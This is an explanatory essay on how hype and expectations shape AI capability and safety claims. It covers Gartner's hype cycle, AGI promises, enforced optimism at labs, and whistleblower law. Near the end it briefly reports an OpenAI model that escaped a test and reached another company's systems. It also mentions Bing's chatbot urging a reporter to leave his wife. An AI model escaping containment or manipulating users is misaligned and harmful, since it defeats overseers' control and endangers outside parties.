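# How expectations shape the debate over what AI can do and whether it is safe

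## What does it mean to study expectations about a technology?

The sociology of expectations is a branch of science and technology studies, which examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how both fit into society. Researchers in this branch study forecasts, promises, roadmaps, warnings and other talk about the future, and what people do because of it. They have done so since the early 1990s, mostly with cases from biotechnology, energy and electronics. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives them many new claims to study. Companies promise that AI will cure diseases, some researchers warn that it could kill everyone, and sceptics answer that it will achieve very little. Investors, governments and students have to act on some mixture of these claims years before anyone can check them.

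### From looking into the future to looking at it

A forecaster asks whether driverless taxis will fill the streets by a certain date, while a sociologist of expectations asks who made that forecast, who repeated it, whose budget rose because of it and which rival project lost its engineers. Brown, Rappert and Webster (2000), in *Contested Futures*, described this as a move from "looking into the future" to "looking at the future". The sociologist can leave open whether the forecast is true, because people act on forecasts before anyone knows, and the effects of their actions can be studied straight away.

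An *expectation*, in this sense, is a statement about a technology's future that people share and act on now, so a private hunch does not count. For example, "AI will do most office work by 2035" becomes an expectation once a university closes its accounting course because of it.

A *promissory claim* is an expectation that someone puts forward to win support for a technology before anyone has shown its value. A start-up makes one when it tells investors that its unfinished AI system will replace a hospital's radiologists. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, thought promise mattered most for technologies that have not reached the market, because investors must keep paying without seeing practical results.

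*Performativity* is the power of a statement about the future to help bring about, or prevent, what it describes. If investors believe a forecast that larger AI models will be far more capable, they pay for the data centres where engineers can train them. A warning can help prevent what it describes. Suppose an official hears that AI will soon help criminals break into the power grid, spends a year securing the grid, and no break-in follows. The warning now looks wrong, even though criminals might have broken in if the official had not acted.

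In *Hope Against Hype*, a study of biotechnology, Brown (2003) pointed out that a promise can fail even when people believe it, because genes and cells may not behave as it requires. Funding can pay for another trial of a gene therapy, but the trial can still fail. Brown also explained that innovators make such big promises because they compete for the same funders and allies, and a modest promise tends to lose.

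Arguments about AI are mostly about two kinds of claim. A *capability claim* is a statement about what an AI system can do, for instance that a model can fix nine in ten of the bugs in a company's software. A *safety claim* is a statement about how likely a system is to cause harm, or how well someone has prevented that harm, for instance that a chatbot's filters stop it from helping anyone make a nerve agent. The *evidence standard* is the kind and amount of evidence either claim must have before people act on it. A hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool based on the seller's test scores has a lower standard than one that waits for a trial on its own patients. A hospital that expects the tool to save hundreds of lives a year may well decide not to wait, so expectations about a technology can affect how much evidence people require.

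### Where the field came from

In *Promising technology*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Van Lente (1993) set out to explain how statements about the future protect some technical work and even make it obligatory. He studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology as a field, and the international race to build high-definition television. His central claim was that promises turn into requirements. The model that grew out of it, the promise-requirement cycle, is still the best known in the study of expectations.

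*Contested Futures* followed seven years later. The "contest" is between groups with different interests and time frames, each trying to get its own future accepted. Its contributors closely examined how language and metaphors make some futures easy to pursue and shut others out. In 2002 scholars from sociology, economics and innovation studies formed the Expectations Network. They started from the observation that young fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology rely heavily on visionary claims, and that the early hype often far exceeds the results. The next year, at a workshop in Utrecht called *Expectations in Science & Technology* (2003), they devoted a whole session to whether hype followed by disappointment is a general pattern. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal overview, then introduced the field to a wider readership.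 The field also drew on neighbouring work, including Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", a pattern in how people's confidence in a technology varies with their distance from it.

Most of the evidence in this literature consists of case studies, and researchers usually choose a case because the technology attracted a lot of attention. These studies show convincingly that expectations can steer money and research, and how. They provide much weaker evidence of how often this happens, or how much expectations matter compared with technical success.

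### Why big expectations outlive small failures

In 2010 Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard, who studied the hype around fuel cells, sorted expectations into three levels. The lowest level concerns a single project, such as the expectation that a company's next AI model will run a small business on its own. The middle level concerns a field, such as the expectation that language models will take over routine office work. The highest level concerns society at large, such as the expectation that machine intelligence will make everybody richer. Expectations about projects change quickly, those about fields last longer, and those about society usually last longest.

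When a project fails, people can blame a lack of money or a poor design and still think a rival might succeed. This reasoning is often sound, since one failure among fifty projects is weak evidence against the whole field. Expectations about a field are also vaguer than those about a project and seldom carry a date, so no single result contradicts them. Expectations about society tend to start from a need, such as cheap clean energy, which remains even after a particular field has failed to meet it. Brown observed that in biotechnology, the innovators, investors and patients whom a shared promise had brought together drifted apart after a disappointment and regrouped around newer fields that had not yet had any failures.

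The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, recounted the excitement of the 1960s, some of it over an early chatbot called ELIZA, and the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s, when interest and investment dried up. The hope of intelligent machines survived both winters, and the people who kept it alive now have a good deal to show for it, but its survival was never evidence that they were right. If no project's failure counts against an expectation, the people who hold it have no way of finding out that they are wrong.

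In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than older ones need). They concluded that the interaction between expectations at different levels affects how well a field copes with disappointment.

### Hype, bubbles and fraud

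In everyday speech, "hype" means exaggeration. Scholars of expectations mostly use the word for a surge of attention and high hopes around a technology, ahead of the evidence. In a speculative bubble, by contrast, buyers push the price of an asset far above what it is worth, often because they expect to resell it for more, and then the price collapses.

Hype and bubbles often occur together. Brown describes how Icelanders, persuaded by powerful promotion, invested large amounts of their own money in deCODE, a company that planned to develop drugs from the nation's genetic records. The shares later fell to less than a tenth of their original value. But a health ministry or a patients' group can also get carried away by hype without buying anything. And unlike a bubble, which bursts, hype can fade slowly or turn out to be justified.

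A burst bubble reveals little about the underlying technology. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill both invested in British railway stocks during the nineteenth-century mania, according to The Economist. The market crashed, but the companies used the money they had already raised to finish the network. The crash of 2000 brought down 135 large internet companies, yet the fibre-optic cables that telecoms firms had paid for during the boom now carry today's internet.

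Fraud differs from both because it involves deceit, typically a knowing falsehood about the present. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors, whom she had misled about what her machines could do at the time. A sincere forecast of what they might do in ten years, however wild, would have been hype. In a sales pitch, people easily slip from "our system will soon do this" to "our system does this." A robot maker that films its machine folding laundry, without showing the person steering it from the next room, misleads viewers about what the machine can already do.

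### The hype cycle and its record

The best-known picture of hype comes from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. Its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the "hype cycle" in 1995, and Gartner has published charts of it ever since. The line on the chart climbs steeply, drops, then rises again more gently and levels off. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explained its five phases:

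1. Technology trigger. A breakthrough, a public demonstration or a press release attracts publicity. Usually there are only laboratory prototypes.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. The press speculates and start-ups crowd in. The first products are expensive and hard to use, and most companies look on without buying.
3. Trough of disillusionment. Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or go under. The survivors keep improving their products.
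4. Slope of enlightenment. Users learn where the technology works and where it does not, and second- and third-generation products appear. At the start of this phase often well under 5 per cent of potential users have adopted it.
5. Plateau of productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30 per cent of the intended users have the technology.

Linden and Fenn wrote that a technology normally takes five to eight years to pass through the whole curve, though fast ones take two to four years and slow ones take a decade or two. They wrote that most technologies follow the curve because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". David Gerard, a technology writer, traces Fenn's curve to an earlier, more careful graph by Howard Fosdick, who held that only technologies with a future would grow the way every vendor promises.

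*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as proof that most of them follow the curve through all five stages. But that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), took its data from Gartner's own charts for 2008 to 2017. Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by consensus, and the curve has only one shape, so a technology that stays on the chart can only move along it. The data therefore record how the analysts moved technologies along the curve, and provide little evidence about whether public hopes or sales rose and fell in that order.

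Many technologies do not follow Gartner's hype cycle through to wide adoption. Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed the hype cycle charts in 2016 and concluded that an "alarming number" of the trends on them were short-lived. The Economist extended his work in 2024, using Gartner's data and some calculations of its own. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and a trough of gloom to wide adoption. About six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough never recovered. Others, like cloud computing, caught on without a boom or a bust.

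These figures also depend on Gartner's placements, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania warned The Economist that such "vibe-based data" permit few firm conclusions, so the exact fractions deserve little trust. Academic studies don't support the standard curve any better. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports, and van Lente and colleagues found that the shape of the hype varied widely across their three cases. In 2026, Tomoya Akiyama, Yin Long and Yoshikuni Yoshida argued that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover. If so, expectations can recover after a slump even if the technology has not matured.

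Gartner has long allowed for exceptions to its hype cycle. Linden and Fenn described "phoenix" technologies, which keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and gave AI as an example. They also described "ghosts", which stay in the trough because there is little demand for them, and technologies that go extinct. Gartner now acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way". Each exception is reasonable, but together they let the model fit almost any history, which makes it little use for forecasting.

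People still use the hype cycle to forecast AI. When investors grew nervous about AI in the summer of 2024, technologists in Silicon Valley replied that the trough is a normal stage on the way to success, according to The Economist. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a presentation for clients, the speaker placed generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in the trough and said only that a technology "might" eventually reach the plateau. The Economist estimates the chance of climbing out at about four in ten, a figure that applies when nothing else is known about the technology. But people know much more about AI, including how well it performs, what it costs and who uses it, and all of that is better evidence than its position on a curve.

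### An interested claim can still be true

The main limit of this approach is that showing whose interests a claim serves does not show that the claim is false. An AI company gains customers when people think its models are powerful, a campaign group gains donors when people think they are dangerous, and a sceptical author sells books by saying they are neither. "AI will transform the economy within ten years" and "AI will not transform the economy within ten years" both have backers who profit from them. If that made a claim false, both would be false, but one of them must be true.

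An interest does affect how much anyone should learn from the speaker's word. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Take the odds on a claim, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance the speaker would say it if true ÷ chance the speaker would say it if false)

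Suppose a seller would call its AI system safe 95 times in 100 if it were safe, and 90 times in 100 if it were not. The seller's claim is then only about 1.06 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not, so a listener who was 30 per cent confident that the system was safe should end at about 31 per cent. The claim should barely change the listener's confidence, so dropping to 10 per cent because the speaker is a seller would be a mistake. Now suppose an outside laboratory tests the system, using a test that a safe system would pass 95 times in 100 and an unsafe one only 10 times. A pass should raise the same listener's confidence from 30 per cent to about 80.

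## How does a promise turn into a requirement?

A promise can oblige people to act even when they only half believe it. An engineer may doubt that hydrogen cars will ever sell, but if her employer has taken government money to build a hydrogen tank of a certain weight by a certain year, she has to build it. Van Lente saw this at several connected levels, so a hope about the future of transport can become a deadline for one laboratory.

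### The cycle at work in hydrogen cars

Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle begins with a general promise that wins attention, such as "hydrogen will replace petrol". That is too vague to build from, so funders and future users turn it into specifications. Drivers want to go about 300 miles between fill-ups, and hydrogen is such a light gas that engineers struggle to fit enough of it into a car. In 2003 the US Department of Energy therefore asked for storage systems in which hydrogen would make up 6 per cent of the total weight by 2010 and 9 per cent by 2015, which gave chemists specific targets to meet.

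The specifications come with a *protected space*, in which researchers get money and time for work that could not yet survive in a market. The Department paid for three research centres on storage materials, and for a few years nobody expected the materials to outperform a petrol tank. Eventually the funders check the results against the milestones and strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise. The cycle then starts again from whatever promise is left. In 2007 the Department gave up on one storage chemical for cars, sodium borohydride. In 2009 it qualified its promise by cutting the 2010 target to 4.5 per cent and the 2015 target to 5.5 per cent.

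### Who promises and who chooses

Sociologists call the people who develop and promote a technology *enactors*, and those who choose whether to fund, adopt or approve it *selectors*. *Arenas of expectations for hydrogen technologies* (Bakker, van Lente and Meeus, 2011) examines both groups in the case of metal hydrides, a way of storing hydrogen in metals that absorb it and release it when heated. Carmakers had no market in hydride tanks to learn from, so selectors had to compare the enactors' expectations instead of prices or customer complaints.

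*Credible expectations* (2012), by the same three researchers, examines why selectors believe some promises and not others. It found that a credible case in the Department's hydrogen programme rested on three arguments: advocates showed how well the technology already worked and how far it had come, laid out a path to better performance, and linked that improvement to something society needs. Advocates of rival technologies can usually make all three arguments. Past progress is fairly easy to check and the need is often real, so a selector should examine the proposed path most closely.

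The Department selected among storage methods, but it was also an enactor of hydrogen as a whole. Bakker and his colleagues found that programmes of this kind drop the losing options as soon as someone challenges the credibility of the larger path. That can be sensible management, but it also helps the larger promise survive the failure of individual options.

*Repair work* is what enactors do to keep a promise credible after disappointing results. They may move the date, present new evidence or find another use for the technology. Some repair is simply learning from experience. When the Department cut its storage targets, it published the new figures, so anyone could see how much it had lowered them. Repair is more worrying when enactors quietly change what counts as success, because selectors then cannot tell whether the work they fund is making progress or is only being described more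 favourably.

### How membrane technology became a field

Van Lente and Arie Rip followed a promise over a much longer period in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. In the 1960s, engineers used membranes to get fresh water from seawater, and doctors used them to clean the blood of patients whose kidneys had failed. Specialists in artificial kidneys had little reason to think they worked in the same field as desalination engineers.

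Researchers and officials came together around the label "membrane technology" and the promise that membranes would become a general way to separate substances. Membranes would also save energy because, unlike distillation, they don't require boiling the mixture. Researchers used the label when they asked for funds, and officials used it to explain what they were funding. Neither group had to settle in advance which membrane would work for which job.

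In the 1980s the Dutch government set up a research programme on membranes. A chemist who wanted its funding had to show how her new plastic would advance membrane technology, so the general promise became a condition of her grant. As more researchers took up the label, the field acquired its own specialists, meetings and journals. Van Lente and Rip described this as a passage from rhetoric to social reality. Advocates had talked about the field before it existed, and researchers and funders created it by acting on that talk.

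The label could help create research posts, but it could not solve technical problems such as membrane clogging, and the technical results were uneven. Reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane under pressure, became the leading method of desalination, while oil refineries still rely mostly on distillation. Someone who knew in 1985 that governments had accepted the promise could have predicted the field's journals much better than the use of membranes in refineries.

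### What AI companies promise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a similarly broad term. It roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though researchers disagree about how general it has to be. OpenAI brought the term into wide use with its 2018 charter, in which it committed to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Companies have since promised that AGI will bring cures for diseases, new sources of energy and faster economic growth.

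Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked closely at how the heads of two AI companies word such promises. The study compares *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words that Sam Altman of OpenAI published in September 2024, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, a far longer one that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the following month. Barkett found four moves in both:

- The writer shows that he is aware of the dangers of hype or the difficulties ahead, and then makes enormous claims anyway. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to imagine a doubled human lifespan.
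- AGI appears as the next stage of history, though particular companies and investors chose to pursue it. Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- The writer admits a risk and quickly folds it into the hopeful story. Altman grants that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- The company seems necessary to the good future, although the essay leaves out its competitors, revenue and investors.

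Barkett concludes that this pattern comes from the firms' position in the industry, not just their leaders' personalities. Two essays are weak evidence for that. Amodei was a research executive at OpenAI until 2020, so the two men may have picked up the same habits. Without essays from other industries, a reader also cannot tell whether the pattern is specific to AI. Barkett acknowledges having no evidence of how readers responded.

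The reading is also a little harsh on Amodei, because his qualification does change the promise. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of the physical world, and these limits are part of why he suggests that AI might speed up biological discovery tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

### How ChatGPT won attention

Before November 2022, few people outside the industry had much reason to care about AGI. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users by the following February. To explain the excitement, Bareis (2026) examined the web pages of six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures (he lists 17), and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. In *Ask Me Anything*, he reports finding four storylines in this material.

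He calls one of them "strategic ignorance", in which companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge while playing down how they worked. ChatGPT's opening page invited people to "Ask me anything", but the early version could not look anything up. It composed its answers from patterns it had learned in text and sometimes invented facts. Meta's BlenderBot, released three months earlier, also gave wrong answers, and it flopped.

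Another storyline, "the weird and eerie", focused on chatbots that seemed to have dark wishes of their own. In the best-known example, the reporter Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The storyline called "the battle" described competition between companies as a war. Bareis found that the newspaper used this metaphor more than the executives did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, even said the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

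In the last storyline, "crossing the line of the normal", AI would bring salvation or extinction. Bareis places its peak in 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed open letters about the dangers of AI. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted one letter's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament. The letters show that a warning can go through the cycle too. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped draft a California bill that would have required safety testing of large models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

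Bareis makes a good case that journalists helped build the excitement rather than just passing on company claims. His evidence does not show how much of ChatGPT's success came from these stories, because he used a single newspaper and interpreted its articles without counting how many fitted each storyline. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT for free and liked it, which is an obvious alternative explanation. Bareis adds that people who spread hype do not care whether their claims are true. Press articles and blog posts cannot establish that, and the claim seems especially doubtful for Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two senior AI scientists who appear on his list beside Altman and Elon Musk.

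### From attention to obligation

Once ChatGPT had the public's attention, other companies had to respond, whatever they thought about AGI. Google had been free to postpone such a product, but it had to build one once Microsoft released its chatbot. Hinton, who was then at Google, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft's release "was the end of the holiday period", because a company that aims to make profits could not let Bing take over from its search engine.

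OpenAI could also offer investors all three of the arguments found in the hydrogen programme. ChatGPT showed how far the technology had come, and Altman and others argued that society needed it, citing abundance and scientific discovery. The path forward came from *scaling laws*. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that language models improve predictably as their builders add computing power, data and size, so companies knew what to buy. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI had a funding round of up to $40 billion, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes as the largest ever for a private technology start-up.

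Microsoft also had a reason to ask what AGI meant, because its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. It stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI whenever it liked. According to press reports, the companies agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. This is an odd measure of intelligence, since a company might earn the money from advertising, but an accountant can check it. OpenAI was far from meeting it in 2025, when it was still losing billions of dollars a year. That October, the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

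Altman, meanwhile, was revising the promise. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In August he told the broadcaster CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He had a point, because the term has many meanings. But if OpenAI drops it, outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the company has done what it set out to do in 2018.

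### Is AGI "deep hype"?

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this vagueness keeps investors putting money in. He defines *deep hype* as a long-running promise to transform civilisation, so distant and uncertain that people can hardly check it today. Ordinary hype fades if results do not come soon. With deep hype, investors feel they must act now, even though the time when results are due never quite arrives.

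He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Each leaves room for hopeful or frightening stories. These stories attract investors, whose money then makes the stories seem more credible.

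Research on nanotechnology gives some reason to doubt that vagueness attracts money so reliably. Parandian, Rip and te Kulve (2012), in *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, studied electronics made from organic materials and drug delivery using tiny particles. Open-ended promises influenced policymakers in both fields, but companies hesitated to invest in particular products because nobody had specified what customers would want. AI investors did not wait, probably because AI companies had chatbots and programming tools to sell in the meantime. If so, the investors were partly paying for products they could try, and the vagueness of AGI explains less of the investment than Belsunces Gonçalves suggests.

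His argument is also hard to test because he selected the statements himself and his theory can explain almost any of them. On his account, a near date creates urgency, a distant one lets the speaker avoid accountability, and hopes and fears both add to the hype. The best available check is to look at what happened to AGI promises that had dates or measurable content.

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The first part of his prediction came true, since programmers began handing whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that year. The effect on companies' output in 2025 is much harder to establish.

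Amodei's essay made a more ambitious promise, that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems and work alone for days or weeks. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The prediction about theorems had come true by December 2026, when *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounted an OpenAI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of computation. But AI still fell short of the prediction about most fields. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

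In May 2025, Bareis reports, von der Leyen said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, not around 2050 as people had once thought. Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hype. She did not define "human reasoning", but she was right about mathematics, at least.

Other predicted dates are still ahead. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and his colleague Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to arrive in 2030. Altman's estimate from September 2024, that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, is much less precise, since two thousand days would end in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038.

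So people could check some AGI promises, and some came at least partly true. That counts against the claim that deep hype keeps AGI promises from being tested against evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves also called AGI "almost entirely speculative" and its horizon "ever-receding". AGI is much less speculative after the progress of 2026, and its horizon has not simply receded. Legg repeated his 2028 estimate in 2023, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates earlier.

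The thesis is better supported on how people word these promises. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could" come in 2026 but might take much longer, so he would not have been wrong if it had not arrived that year. His largest promise, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, depends on powerful AI arriving first. As long as people disagree about whether it has arrived, they cannot agree on when those 5 to 10 years end.

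## Why is it costly to voice doubt inside a promising field?

An engineer working on a hydrogen tank with government money may doubt that hydrogen cars will ever sell. She has a good reason to keep quiet, because if she told the government and it believed her, it might cancel the project, and she and her colleagues would need new jobs.

In a field with *enforced optimism*, people are penalized for voicing doubt, whatever they privately believe. The term is a plain description, not the name of an established theory. Doubters may be dismissed, or they may lose a grant to someone more optimistic.

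To an outsider, sincere optimism can sound the same as optimism from people who are afraid to voice doubt. People who believe in a technology tend to apply for jobs in it, and those who stop believing tend to leave, so a laboratory may be full of optimists even if nobody there would suffer for disagreeing. To tell the two apart, one has to compare what people say in public with what they say in private, and find out what happened to those who voiced doubts.

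Voicing doubt can put people at a disadvantage because they compete for money, because their contracts and shares penalise them for criticism, or because those who profit from a promise have often left by the time it fails.

### Competing for the same money

Suppose two labs want money from the same funder, and each can describe its plans modestly or inflate them. The table gives made-up amounts in millions of pounds, with Lab A's share first.

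| | Lab B is modest | Lab B inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is modest** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **Lab A inflates** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If Lab B is modest, Lab A's director gets 70 million by inflating her claims and 50 million by being modest. If Lab B inflates its claims, she gets 40 million by inflating hers and 20 million by being modest. Either way, she gets 20 million more by inflating, and so does Lab B's director. So both inflate and get 40 million each, although they would have got 50 million each if both had been modest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if neither director believes her own claims.

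A penalty of more than 20 million for inflated claims would make modesty the better choice. If the funder catches only one inflated claim in four, the penalty has to exceed 80 million to have the same effect on average.

The labs might also restrain each other if they compete every year. Suppose each stays modest until the other inflates, and then inflates for good. A director who inflates first gains 20 million this year and loses 10 million in every later year. If she values each year's money at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, modesty pays when

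10 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 20, which means *d* ≥ 2/3.

A director who has an even chance of leaving each year, and cares only about the money she will be there to spend, has a *d* of at most 1/2, so she should inflate her promises. The arrangement also requires each lab to see what the other is promising, but grant applications are usually confidential.

For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK between 2017 and 2019. They said hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than the researchers could deliver. Yet many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. A computer vision specialist said he had to be "kind of bullish" about what his research might achieve.

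Another interviewee complained that funding projects based on promises "just produces better promises". He suggested paying institutions for good work they had already done. That would remove much of the reward for exaggerating, but a new laboratory with no results would struggle to get started.

One researcher told Galanos that his group took money for one thing and used it for another, because nobody checked on the work after awarding the grant. If he is right, he could expect almost no penalty for inflating his applications. Galanos thought that researchers with narrower specialisms could not get away with this so easily. The interviews are good evidence that researchers believe modest applications lose grants, but measuring how many are lost would require comparing modest and inflated applications for similar work.

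Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, extends the argument to companies. Investors have put a lot of money into AI and expect quick returns, so developers gain by exaggerating how fast and original their work is and by playing down worries about safety and reliability. Thais gives the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. The organisers barred Baidu for a year, and penalties of this kind could deter companies from exaggerating.

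Companies can face a similar choice in how they act. In early 2026 Anthropic refused on safety grounds to give the US Defense Department what it wanted. The Department cut its use of Anthropic's models, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

In August, OpenAI did something close to holding back alone, which a lab in the two-lab game would never do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model over possible cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its safeguards. OpenAI may have feared the damage from a disaster, or its managers may simply have wanted to prevent one, and the payoffs in the table include neither motive. The delay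 was short. By early September, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra broadly, with its strongest cybersecurity abilities limited to trusted testers at first.

### Who is left when a promise fails

People who make a promise often collect the grant, the promotion or the profit from selling shares years before anyone can check it, and they may have moved on by then. Sometimes strangers are harmed, as when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. An employee who voices doubt early therefore costs her colleagues money, mostly for the benefit of people she will never meet.

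The sociologist Göde Both (2020) observed this on a small scale in *Keeping Autonomous Driving Alive*. Between June 2012 and November 2015, he visited a team at the Free University of Berlin that was building a driverless car. A €2.2 million project had paid for 12 researchers and 8 student assistants, but the money had run out and many had left for well-paid jobs in the car industry. The core group shrank from eight to five during his fieldwork. Meanwhile, the press became increasingly interested. One member said journalists called him "every other day", and another complained that for two years the team had only been showing the car to the press while development stood still.

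In February 2013 a German television crew asked to film the team steering the car from a tablet computer, as an earlier video had shown. Nobody had used the software for a long time, and it had never worked well. Its author, who had made the original demonstration, had left. The two members who now had to repeat the demonstration decided to ask him to help them for "old time's sake".

Another of the team's videos, captioned "It needs no driver", shows the car driving around a disused airport with nobody visible inside. A team member was crouching out of sight with his finger on an emergency stop button. On public roads the team always had a safety driver at the wheel.

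Some members spoke frankly to Both, who had trained as a computer scientist, about how hard it was to automate driving. Others treated him like a journalist and tried to "sell" him the idea. We would expect this if members were penalized for expressing doubt in public, but it is weak evidence that they were. People normally give colleagues more technical detail than they give reporters, and the more enthusiastic members may have believed what they said.

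Hype also lost the team some respect. A researcher from abroad e-mailed to ask, "is your project a real project?", because the website had plenty of videos and no publications. In August 2014 two members asked everyone for a list of their papers, and the team later moved the videos to a page of past projects. So whether optimism helped the team depended on the audience, because journalists wanted a driverless car and other roboticists wanted to see the research.

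### Contracts and shares

Competition discourages people from voicing doubt without anybody intending it, but a contract can do so deliberately. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI withdrew the terms after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). This is the clearest case of enforced optimism at an AI company, because the penalty was explicit and applied whether or not the criticism was true. It also shows that publicity can make such terms too embarrassing to keep.

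That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as the design of their models, but an agreement that covers almost everything can also stop employees from disclosing evidence of danger.

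Owning shares can discourage employees from criticising their company, even without a special contract. If an employee holds $2 million in shares and her public warning lowers their price by 5 per cent, she loses $100,000, and her colleagues lose money too. This incentive matters more as companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how the two companies had to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. A public warning from an employee could worry both investors and governments.

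Disputes over particular employees are harder to interpret. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and that the company had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. The paper came out the following March, so the dispute did not suppress its findings.

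In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell from the public accounts who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the remaining staff take a message from the uncertainty itself. That seems right, since an employee who cannot tell why a colleague lost her job may well decide to be careful. But the uncertainty would have the same effect if OpenAI had acted fairly, so the effect is not evidence of retaliation.

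### What the law protects

The United States has no single federal law that protects whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Protections for private employees mostly depend on the kind of wrongdoing they report, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the gravest AI risks are not illegal. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

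California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects safety warnings only when they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee may have trouble showing in advance that a fault is that serious. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of workers the law covers and weakened its safeguards.

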